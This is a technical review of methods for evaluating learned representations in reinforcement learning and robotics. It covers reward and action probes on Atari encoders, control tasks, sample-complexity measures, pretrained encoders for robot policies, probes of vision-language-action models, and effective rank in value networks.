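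To measure how well agents learn on each encoder, Zhang and colleagues kept it frozen and trained the layers above it ten times per game with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, and took 8 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 10 minutes for a probe. Ten runs therefore took roughly 500 to 700 times as long in total as one probe, and Zhang and colleagues put the saving at up to 600 times. Both tests also require a trained encoder, which took two to eight days to produce.

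### A collapsed encoder

The encoders in this study learned by predicting their own future features. A forward model takes the current features and the agent's actions and predicts the features some steps later. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every screen makes its own future features perfectly predictable. The training loss cannot reveal this failure, which researchers call collapse, because a fully collapsed encoder has a very low prediction loss.

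One of the objectives, BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"), is meant to prevent collapse by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. With BYOL alone, reward F1 was only 25.9 and action F1 was 5.9. Zhang and colleagues then added an inverse loss, which trains the network to predict the action from the features before and after it. Reward F1 rose to 57.3 and action F1 to 22.6. Adding a loss that trains the network to reach sampled goals raised them to 63.4 and 23.2. Earlier researchers had found from full training runs that BYOL collapses without the inverse loss, so the probe reproduced a known result with a small fraction of the computation.

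The main alternative to BYOL was Barlow Twins, which pushes each feature to agree with its own prediction and to be uncorrelated with the other features. Used alone, it reached a reward F1 of 56.2, so it was much less prone to collapse than BYOL.

### How well the probes rank encoders

A probe that detects collapse could still be useless for choosing among encoders that work. Zhang and colleagues measured its usefulness for this with Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. The researcher ranks the $n$ encoders by probe score and again by game score, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each encoder, and computes

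$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n^3 - n}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order of the encoders, so it doesn't measure how much better one is than the next.

The table lists Zhang and colleagues' nine setups, with ranks in brackets. The game score is the interquartile mean described earlier, where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play. "Random target" means the encoder learned to predict the features of a frozen network with random weights. The forward model was a convolutional network or a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a network with memory), and some GRUs had random variables to represent uncertainty.

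| Objectives | Forward model | Encoder size | Reward F1 | Action F1 | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow with random target, inverse | GRU, random variables | Large | 70.3 (1) | 26.7 (3) | 0.96 (1) |
| Barlow, inverse | GRU, random variables | Large | 69.0 (2) | 27.7 (1) | 0.58 (3) |
| Barlow with random target, inverse | GRU, random variables | Medium | 67.7 (3) | 25.8 (5) | 0.83 (2) |
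| Barlow, inverse | GRU, random variables | Medium | 67.4 (4) | 26.2 (4) | 0.50 (4) |
| BYOL, inverse, goal | Convolutional | Medium | 64.9 (5) | 22.7 (9) | 0.34 (7) |
| BYOL, inverse, goal | GRU, random variables | Medium | 63.4 (6) | 23.2 (8) | 0.37 (5) |
| BYOL, inverse, goal | GRU | Medium | 62.2 (7) | 26.9 (2) | 0.35 (6) |
| Barlow | GRU, random variables | Medium | 56.2 (8) | 24.4 (7) | 0.30 (8) |
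| Barlow, inverse, goal | Convolutional | Medium | 52.7 (9) | 24.8 (6) | 0.24 (9) |

For reward F1, the squared rank differences from top to bottom are 0, 1, 1, 0, 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 8. The coefficient is therefore

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{9^3 - 9} = 1 - \frac{48}{720} \approx 0.93$$

For action F1, the squared rank differences sum to 56, which gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.53. The paper's text gives 0.39, apparently because it refers to seven setups while the table has nine. Leaving out the two setups with the lowest game scores gives 0.39 for the action probe and lowers the reward probe's coefficient to 0.86. With either seven or nine setups, the reward probe is clearly the better guide.

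The coefficient of 0.93 is imprecise because it comes from only nine setups. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 0.99, and even that assumes the nine encoders are independent, although they are combinations of a few shared parts. The probe can also misrank encoders whose probe scores are close. The large Barlow encoder has a higher reward F1 than the medium one with a random target (69.0 against 67.7) but a lower score in the games (0.58 against 0.83).

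Some of the differences in game score depend heavily on a single game. The two medium Barlow encoders with an inverse loss have almost the same reward F1, 67.4 and 67.7, but their game scores are 0.50 and 0.83. On Demon Attack, the first averaged 1,049 points and the second 4,373. If the second had also averaged 1,049, their overall scores would have been about equal. Zhang and colleagues computed the correlation for each game separately and found it significant at the 1 percent level in only three of the nine.

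Two further checks favour the reward probe. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on frames from the fully trained DQN agent, the coefficient was the same as with the early frames. They also compared it with Anand and colleagues' memory probes on the four games that both studies cover, where the reward probe's coefficient was 0.78 and the memory probes' was 0.53. With so few encoders, this gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that probing for true game variables is a better way to assess encoders than probing for reward.

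*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides the best additional evidence, and it comes from a separate group. It reports both probe scores and game scores for 11 pretrained encoders on 26 games. The squared rank differences sum to 12 for the reward probe and 24 for the action probe, which gives rank correlations with game score of about 0.95 and 0.89. These encoders were more varied than Zhang and colleagues' nine, and included a variational autoencoder and a network trained to imitate recorded actions. The reward probe's success therefore doesn't depend on one family of methods, and the action probe looks better here than in the original study. But both groups used the same benchmark and the same archive of recordings.

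### Where the rankings stop helping

Neither probe can be used on recordings that contain neither rewards nor expert actions, and the reward probe has little to learn from when rewards are very sparse.

The target can also be too easy. Zhang and colleagues point out that if rewarded screens look completely different from the rest, even an untrained encoder will separate them, and all encoders will score about the same apart from noise. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, networks that learn to simulate a game, on Breakout and ran the same linear probe on the raw pixels for comparison. Both models gave an R² above 0.99 for the paddle's position and for the score, but the pixels did too, so these results don't show what the models had learned. The ball's horizontal position was a better test, with an R² of −1.31 from the pixels and 0.85 and 0.81 from the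 two models.

Agents can perform very differently even when their probe scores are high and nearly equal. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, trained world models for a task in which a robot pushes a block to a target. Four of the models differed by at most 0.03 in R² on probes for the state and for actions, but their success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent. The robot planned by simulating many action sequences and favouring those whose predicted features ended up closest to the features of the goal. This requires distances between features to match real progress, which a linear probe does not test because it can give some features large weights and ignore others. To test it, the researchers ranked random plans by feature distance and by real distance to the goal. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for the worst of the four models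 and 0.41 to 0.42 for the others. A policy network trained on top of the features could learn its own weights, so the problem should be less severe for the Atari agents.

Probe scores are comparable only if they come from the same procedure. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a world model for a navigation task with two rooms. In the training logs, linear probe scores for the agent's position differed by about five points between two versions of the code. Under a single protocol, the scores were 0.9977 and 0.9971.

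The Atari correlations also apply only to agents whose encoder stays frozen. Lee and colleagues found that their encoder gave a game score of 0.45 when frozen, 0.37 when it kept learning with the policy, and 0.60 when it kept learning and they also reset the policy's weights at intervals. The probes had predicted scores for frozen encoders, so the encoders might rank differently in the setup that worked best. A good probe score also doesn't show that a policy uses the information the probe detected, or that the probe would still work on screens unlike the recorded ones.

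### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe has its own weights, and with enough of them it can learn the answers from the training labels even if the encoder has done little to organize the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a pretrained language network. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it fixed, so that "dog", for example, might always be tag 17. English grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

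A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent accurate on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did nearly as well on random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

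Selectivity can also change which features look better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have the higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because there is no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing if the aim is to find out what information the features contain. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply when the question is whether a simple learner can read that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the trained network was replaced with a random one, so it depends on the features too. Low selectivity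 can therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the features make words easy to identify. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes.

An Atari version could randomly assign "reward" or "no reward" to each position of the player's character and test whether a probe can learn the assignment. The study of Breakout world models ran a different check, shuffling the labels across frames. Shuffling leaves no rule that carries over to new frames, so every probe fails on held-out data, however much it can memorize.

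Zhang and colleagues report no control task, but their probes are linear, which reduces the problem without removing it. Their large encoder outputs 4,704 numbers per screen and the medium one 3,136, so a probe that reads them all has 50% more weights on the large encoder. This may explain a little of the large encoder's higher reward F1. The lack of a control task matters most when someone cites a reward F1 of 70 as evidence that an encoder has learned what earns points. It is less of a concern when the aim is only to pick an encoder, because a probe that ranks encoders correctly is useful regardless of why it works.

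### How much data a predictor needs

A probe's score also depends on how many labelled examples it gets, and changing that number can reverse a ranking of representations. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore train probes on datasets of many sizes. They plot held-out loss against dataset size to get a loss-data curve, of which an ordinary probe score is a single point.

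They compared three sets of features for recognizing handwritten digits: the raw pixels, features from a variational autoencoder trained on the digits, and features from a network trained to classify colour photographs. With 60 labelled digits, the autoencoder's features were best, with a loss of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the photograph network's features and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 labelled digits, the autoencoder's features were worst, with a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph network's features and 0.10 for the pixels. A researcher with only 60 labels would have chosen the features that were worst with more data.

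To avoid this, Whitney and colleagues fix the loss instead of the number of examples. The researcher chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task, and the sample complexity is the smallest dataset that achieves it:

$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

$L(n)$ is the expected held-out loss after training on $n$ examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the photograph network's features needed 3,395 digits and the pixels needed 31,936. The autoencoder's features needed more than the 31,936 available. With only 60 digits, the method returns "more than 60" for all three, so the researcher knows it is too early to choose.

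A second measure, surplus description length, also takes account of how bad the predictions are along the way. It adds up the loss in excess of $\varepsilon$ over all dataset sizes:

$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\ L(n)-\varepsilon\big)$$

On a plot, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. The area was 261 for the photograph network's features and 1,837 for the pixels. Both measures still depend on the type of probe and the choice of $\varepsilon$. To set $\varepsilon$, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the raw data and using its loss.

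People want a pretrained encoder to help a new policy learn from less experience, and these measures come closer to capturing that than a single F1 score does. They require more probes, but Whitney and colleagues' software trains enough for a whole curve in about two minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers tested the measures on digits and parts of speech, not on agents, so their results do not show whether sample complexity would predict Atari scores better than reward F1 does. They also concede that an ordinary score at a fixed dataset size may be reasonable when only a fixed amount of data will ever be available. Atari 100k fixes play at 100,000 steps, but the agent's actions determine how many of those steps bring a reward.

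## Pretrained encoders judged by robot performance

Researchers trust a probe mainly when its scores match downstream performance, which is how well new policies perform when trained on top of the encoder. In robotics, most researchers judge a representation by downstream performance itself. They pretrain an encoder, often on photographs or videos unrelated to the robot, and then either freeze its weights or keep updating them while the policy learns, which is called fine-tuning. They train a policy on each encoder and compare how often the robot completes its task.

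How good a pretrained encoder looks depends partly on the baseline. Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, found that policies using features from ordinary image datasets could match or beat policies given the simulator's true state. But Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, found that a small network trained from scratch was competitive with frozen pretrained encoders. They attribute this to the gap between the pretraining images and the robots' images, which fine-tuning narrowed.

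### A robot finger and 11,520 policies

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues ran this procedure on an unusually large scale in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022). Their robot is a finger with three joints that has to reach a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or push it to a target. They trained 240 variational autoencoders on simulated images with cubes of eight colours, each reducing an image to 10 features. They then froze the encoders and trained 9,600 policies to reach the cube and 1,920 to push it, using only four of the colours. The policies took about 87 years of processor time, which explains the interest in tests that need less computation.

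The researchers tested the policies in the training environment and under six shifts. Two shifts changed the cube's colour, either to one that the encoder had seen but the policy had not, or to one new to both. Three replaced the cube with a sphere, in either of those groups of colours or in the colours the policy had already seen. The last shift was from the simulator to the real robot.

Every reaching policy scored almost perfectly in the training environment, so success there was of little use for comparing the encoders. Small differences in training reward still predicted reward on colours new only to the policy, but not on colours new to both the policy and the encoder.

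A supervised task was a better guide. The researchers trained small two-layer networks to predict quantities such as the cube's position and rotation from the features of images with some colours, then measured the error on images with other colours. Encoders with low error under such a shift tended to produce agents that coped with a similar shift. Prediction accuracy on familiar colours did not help predict how agents would perform when the colours were new to the encoder. Training a reaching policy took about 1,000 times as much computation as this prediction task.

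The result carried over to the real robot. Träuble and colleagues ran 960 reaching policies on the robot with a red cube and no further training, and the policies with the best prediction scores on real images tended to get closest to the cube. They then tested 50 high-scoring policies with green and blue cubes, and about 80 percent put the finger within 5 cm of the cube. They ran no low-scoring policies in this second test, so the evidence for the score comes from the correlation across the 960.

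The study also casts doubt on the popular idea that good encoders store separate factors in separate features. Encoders that did this had a slight advantage on reaching, but it disappeared when the researchers compared encoders with similar prediction accuracy. All 240 encoders were autoencoders of two related types, so other kinds might behave differently.

### Rankings that change with the learner

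Träuble and colleagues used one learning algorithm throughout. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, compared three, with 14 frozen vision models and 21 simulated tasks. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning. The second, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The third gives the agent a reward computed from the encoder's own features. In its simplest form, this reward is

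$$r_t = -\lVert f(o_t) - f(o^e_T)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $o_t$ is the current image and $o^e_T$ is the last image of an expert's demonstration. The experiments used a more elaborate distance that compares whole trajectories.

R3M, an encoder pretrained on videos of people, was the best of the 14 encoders under behaviour cloning but the second worst with the visual reward, where its success rate was 25 percent. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored close to zero with the visual reward on all three sets of tasks.

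These reversals probably have the same cause as the differences between the block-pushing world models in the previous section. The visual reward uses distances between whole feature vectors, while a policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn how much weight to give each feature. In the masked autoencoder's feature space, nearly all the images in a second demonstration were equally far from any given image, so the distances contained almost no information about progress. Hu and colleagues also found that different tests that need little compute predicted success with the two methods. In a simulated kitchen, the error of a linear probe for the true state had a rank correlation of −0.73 with success under behaviour cloning. Success with the visual reward had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy at classifying photographs by their nearest neighbours in feature space.

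Reinforcement learning gave no stable ranking of the encoders. When the researchers repeated one set of runs with six new random seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating encoders with the other two methods, whose results are more repeatable. But those methods give sharply different results for R3M, so neither can replace the other, and someone who needs an encoder for reinforcement learning can't simply adopt either ranking.

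*Patch Policy* (2026) reports that, for any given task, the ranking of five pretrained encoders stayed very consistent across policy architectures. This is compatible with the changes in ranking that Hu and colleagues found, because they changed the source of the training signal and not just the network that received the features.

Rankings of training losses are no more stable across environments. *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) compares agents that learned from both reward and self-supervised losses with agents that added only image augmentation to reward learning, meaning they trained on randomly cropped or shifted copies of the images. On six simulated control tasks, 11 of the 19 methods with self-supervised losses failed to improve on a baseline with augmentation alone, and the best method overall used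 no such loss. On seven Atari games, augmentation lowered the overall score, and an autoencoder loss gave the only clear improvement. On a real robot arm, simple augmentation performed best, and an agent without any augmentation failed to learn the task. The encoders kept learning along with the policy, so the study compares training methods rather than frozen features.

### Twenty encoders on two sets of tasks

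In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the learner fixed and changed the robot and the tasks. They used demonstrations to train policies on top of 20 frozen encoders. One set of 12 tasks has a humanoid robot in a kitchen, and the other has two robot arms working at a table. The results table gives success rates in percent for seven of the encoders, with ranks among all 20 in brackets.

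| Encoder | Pretraining | Kitchen | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 3D geometry | 35.4 (1) | 50.0 (4) |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 32.3 (3) | 49.4 (5) |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 31.2 (4) | 30.4 (13) |
| VC-1 | For robots | 28.4 (7) | 25.1 (16) |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Self-supervised | 18.7 (15) | 39.6 (10) |
| DepthVLM | Vision and language | 18.5 (16) | 53.7 (1) |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 11.4 (20) | 21.3 (18) |

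The rank correlation between the two sets is only 0.43 across all 20 encoders. The sets differ in their robots, cameras, tasks and amounts of data, so the study can't isolate which difference changes the encoders' ranking.

An encoder's score also depends on how the policy receives its features. These encoders output a list of features, called a token, for each small patch of the image. When Liang and colleagues averaged each image's tokens into one, DINOv2's success on the kitchen tasks fell from 32.3 to 9.9 percent. But more tokens are not always better. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.0 percent success on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, when each view was compressed to 48 tokens, and 83.2 percent when the policy received all the original tokens. Starting from random weights instead of a pretrained encoder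 still gave 78.1 percent, so a respectable score on this benchmark is weak evidence that pretraining produced good features.

Fine-tuning can also change which encoder looks best. On the table tasks, VGGT-Ω and DINOv2 scored almost the same when frozen, at 50.0 and 49.4 percent, but fine-tuning raised VGGT-Ω to 76.1 percent and DINOv2 only to 51.6.

Training policies takes a lot of compute, so researchers have again looked for tests that take less. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) trained linear layers on the encoders' features to predict the simulator's full state, including the objects' positions and shapes and the robot's joint angles. The combined prediction score had an average correlation of 0.75 with policy success over four sets of tasks. An earlier proposed test, which measures how well the features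 separate objects from the background, had an average correlation of −0.04. The study included only nine encoders, and with that few, a correlation of 0.75 on a single set of tasks has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

Liang and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with rank correlations of −0.39 to −0.62 between their vision encoders' error in predicting the robot's state and success. One of their best measures was the error in predicting the robot's commanded movement from two images 16 steps apart. On the table tasks, this error had a correlation of −0.75 with success, and the five encoders with the lowest error included one within half a point of the best. On the kitchen tasks, choosing five encoders this way did worse than choosing five at random.

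On the table tasks, all five encoders that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned produced better policies after fine-tuning, but the objects' positions became harder to predict from the features of four of them. Someone who relied on the object probe would have concluded that these four had got worse.

### Probing vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually build one by further training a model pretrained on images and text, using robot demonstrations. Its success rate depends on interpreting the instruction correctly, recognising the objects and moving accurately. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested VLAs on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar situations they often showed coherent intentions but executed them badly. A failed attempt therefore doesn't prove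 that the model represents the scene poorly.

A model that succeeds under the usual conditions can also fail much more often when the instruction is reworded. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested models with an instruction that renamed the object and indicated that it was heavier. The success rate of one model, SmolVLA, fell from 0.71 to 0.12, and the new wording alone accounted for nearly all of the drop.

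In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) used probes to investigate this kind of failure. For each of four sets of ten LIBERO tasks, they trained the VLA Pi0 on the tasks in succession, mixing in examples from earlier ones. It hardly forgot anything under the original conditions. They also tested it with changes to the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, wording, sensor noise or the robot's starting position. In one set, success just after learning a task averaged 0.91 under the original conditions and 0.64 under the changed ones. Training on further tasks then lowered success under the changed conditions by another 0.48 on average.

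The researchers fitted linear probes to predict the three-dimensional positions of the robot's wrist and of the object it had to handle. The wrist is easier to locate because Pi0 receives the robot's joint state as an input. Probes trained and tested under the original conditions predicted the wrist's position well. Under the changed conditions, the same probes had a median R² for the object's position of −1.32 on the features that combine vision and language, and −3.33 on those in the part of the network that generates actions.

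To see how R² can fall so far below zero, it helps to write it out:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat p_i - p_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert p_i - \bar p\rVert^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is a true position, $\hat p_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar p$ is the average true position in the test data. The fraction divides the probe's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average. It has no upper limit, and a score of −3.33 means the probe's squared error is 4.33 times that of always guessing the average.

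A probe can make errors this large when it extrapolates beyond the range of features it was trained on. Suppose one feature tracks a mug's position and another tracks brightness, which stays between 0.99 and 1.01 in training. The probe may give brightness a weight of 30, because this moves its training predictions by at most 0.3 cm. In a brighter room, the brightness feature rises to 1.1 and shifts every prediction by 3 cm. If the mug stands at 9, 10 and 11 cm from the table's edge in three test images, the probe predicts 12, 13 and 14. Its squared errors sum to 27, the squared distances from the average sum to 2, and R² is $1 - 27/2 = -12.5$. Yet the predictions have the right order and spacing, and a new probe trained in the brighter room could be perfect. Ruiz and colleagues used ordinary least squares with no penalty on large weights, which leaves probes open to this problem.

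Ruiz and colleagues therefore also trained new probes under the changed conditions. In most cases these did much better than the transferred probes, though not as well as the original probes had under the original conditions. At least some of the information was still present in the features, but in a form the original probes could no longer decode. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that this misalignment may help explain why the robot fails. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one seed. Pi0 also generates its actions with a large nonlinear network, which might still work after a shift that makes a linear probe fail.

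The probes may also underestimate how much the features contain, because Ruiz and colleagues averaged all the tokens into one vector before probing. *ProbeAct* (2026) reports that in another study of VLAs, object positions were easier to read at every layer from features that kept the image's layout than from averaged features.

### From one task to many goals

A high success rate shows that a particular learner, with a particular amount of data, could find a good enough policy for one task using these features. Another learner may fail with the same features, as R3M's results show, and the features may lack information that the task did not require. For example, the lamp encoder was sufficient only while the lamp stayed in place. A low success rate is even less informative, because the encoder may not be the cause.

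Competence at many goals is much stronger evidence. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent with sufficiently broad competence must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of how likely each possible next state is, given any state and action.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then compute, for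 each transition with true probability $p$, an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent ($\delta = 0$), the error is at most 0.1 when $n = 51$ and at most 0.01 when $n = 5{,}001$. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at $n = 51$ is about 0.02, twice the probability, so a capable agent may know very little about rare events.

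The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. A researcher offers the agent two ways to succeed: the gate opens at most 30 times in 50 pulls, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The researcher then repeats the choice with numbers other than 30. If the agent's choice switches at about 35, the gate opens on roughly 70 percent of pulls.

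Agents that optimize only for the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about the transition probabilities. They also tested agents that violate the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from an agent whose average performance on long goals was good.

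The theorem does not justify inferring from one success rate that a representation is good. Robot benchmarks test tens of tasks, far fewer than the theorem requires, and cameras rarely show the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden states, randomness and less general agents, which brings its assumptions somewhat closer to the conditions of robot benchmarks.

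The theorem also concerns the policy as a whole, so the knowledge of what each action does could be entirely in the layers above a frozen encoder. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

Competence at many goals in one environment also doesn't guarantee competence in another. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, because it can depend on which variables cause which. If the lamp always hangs above the door, a robot could learn to reach every spot in its training rooms, and have an accurate model of them, without learning whether the lamp or the door lets it out.

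## Effective rank and inactive neurons in value networks

Probes require labels, and measuring downstream performance requires training a new policy for every encoder. Some statistics require only the features, so researchers can calculate them with little compute at any point in training. Two common ones are effective rank, which is the number of directions in which the features vary substantially, and the share of neurons that have stopped responding to the input. Researchers mostly apply them to the last hidden layer of a network that is still learning, to detect when an agent's features deteriorate.

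### Three ways to count directions

Suppose a researcher passes $N$ screens through an encoder with $D$ features and stores the results in an $N \times D$ matrix $\Phi$. Singular value decomposition finds $D$ perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how far the screens' features extend along it. If a singular value is zero, no screen's features have any component in that direction.

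Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define effective rank as the smallest number of directions, largest first, whose singular values make up at least 99 percent of the total:

$$\mathrm{rank}_{99}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, square the singular values before adding them up, which gives the large ones more weight. A third measure, RankMe, has no threshold. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, give it as the exponential of an entropy:

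$$\mathrm{RankMe}(\Phi) = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

RankMe is $D$ when all the singular values are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero.

Suppose five features have singular values of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1. The first four make up exactly 99 percent of the total, so the rank under Kumar and colleagues' definition is 4. The squares are 2,500, 900, 225, 16 and 1, and the first three make up 99.5 percent of their total, so the squared version gives 3. The entropy of the normalized singular values is about 1.17, so RankMe is about 3.2. If the last two singular values were 3.9 and 1.1 instead, the first definition would give 5, while RankMe would hardly change.

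The definitions can disagree by far more than this. If a matrix of 512 features has one singular value of 1,000 and 511 of 1, the three ranks are 497, 1 and about 16. Moalla and colleagues found that the values from several definitions differed significantly, although they often rose and fell together. A rank of 100 in one paper and 20 in another may therefore describe the same features.

Rank also depends on which observations the researcher uses. If a robot is stuck in a corner, its camera images are nearly identical, and almost any encoder will produce low-rank features from them. Using a fixed set of saved observations, as Mnih and colleagues did to track predicted values, avoids this problem.

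Effective rank can change while the policy stays the same, even on fixed observations. Suppose each direction in the five-feature example corresponds to a single feature. Multiplying the first feature by 100 and dividing the output layer's weights on it by 100 leaves every action value unchanged. But the first singular value is now 5,000 out of a total of 5,050, so the effective rank drops from 4 to 1.

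### Falling rank and falling return

Kumar and colleagues measured rank in value-based agents on small grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Some agents gathered their own experience, and others learned offline from a fixed set of recordings. In the offline Atari runs, rank fell after an initial learning period, often to between 20 and 100 for a layer with 512 features, and return generally fell with it. Four times as much data did not prevent the decline. Among agents that gathered their own data, more weight updates per step of experience made rank fall sooner and return worse.

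The researchers traced the decline to bootstrapping, which uses the network's own earlier estimates as training targets. Rank still fell when they restarted the network from fresh weights in every round of training, and when they evaluated a fixed policy instead of improving it. It did not collapse when they trained the network on returns an agent had actually received.

Kumar and colleagues explain the fall in rank with a simplified model in which each round of fitting recovers only a fraction $g/(g+c)$ of the target along a given direction. Here $g$ is larger for directions the network learns easily, and $c$ is the strength of its bias toward simple solutions. The next round starts from this reduced estimate. If there are no rewards and every state leads back to itself, then even without discounting, a direction with a fraction of 0.9 keeps 59 percent of its original size after five rounds,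 while one with a fraction of 0.5 keeps 3 percent. Nonzero rewards add to the targets each round, so rank need not fall every time. Under a technical assumption about the environment and the network, Kumar and colleagues proved that there is an infinite sequence of rounds in which the rank of the matrix that turns rewards into value estimates never rises from one round in the sequence to the next.

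In the grid worlds, the correct values can be computed, so it was possible to check whether a linear layer on the features could fit them. The error of this fit grew as the rank collapsed. This is better evidence about the features than the fall in return, because it tests them separately from the policy.

A rank of 20 may be high enough for Atari, though. DQN's output layer computes at most 18 action values. An encoder whose features were the correct action values would have a rank of 18 or less and still allow perfect play. But nobody knows the correct values in advance, and the targets keep changing during training. Features that suit only the current estimates may be unable to fit later ones.

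Kumar and colleagues also tried to raise the rank directly by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty was the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. The table shows how this changed median performance.

| Agent | Data | Change in median performance |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Offline | +74.5% |
| CQL | Offline | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Own experience | +20.6% |
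| DQN | Own experience | −11.5% |

CQL (conservative Q-learning) is an offline method designed to avoid overestimating actions missing from the data. In the offline experiments, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 games and CQL on 11. Kumar and colleagues concede that the penalty treats a symptom, not the root cause.

### A link that holds only in some settings

*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used the same definition of rank and found that picking the agent with the highest rank is not a reliable way to get the best returns. When only the learning rate of one offline algorithm varied on Atari, agents with higher ranks tended to earn higher returns. When the study included more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

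Much of the difference came from the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU (rectified linear unit), outputs zero for any negative input. A ReLU neuron can get stuck at zero for every input, and is then called dead. Dead neurons limit the rank, so if 400 of 512 neurons are dead, the rank can be at most 112. Tanh, an alternative, has no flat region where its output is zero.

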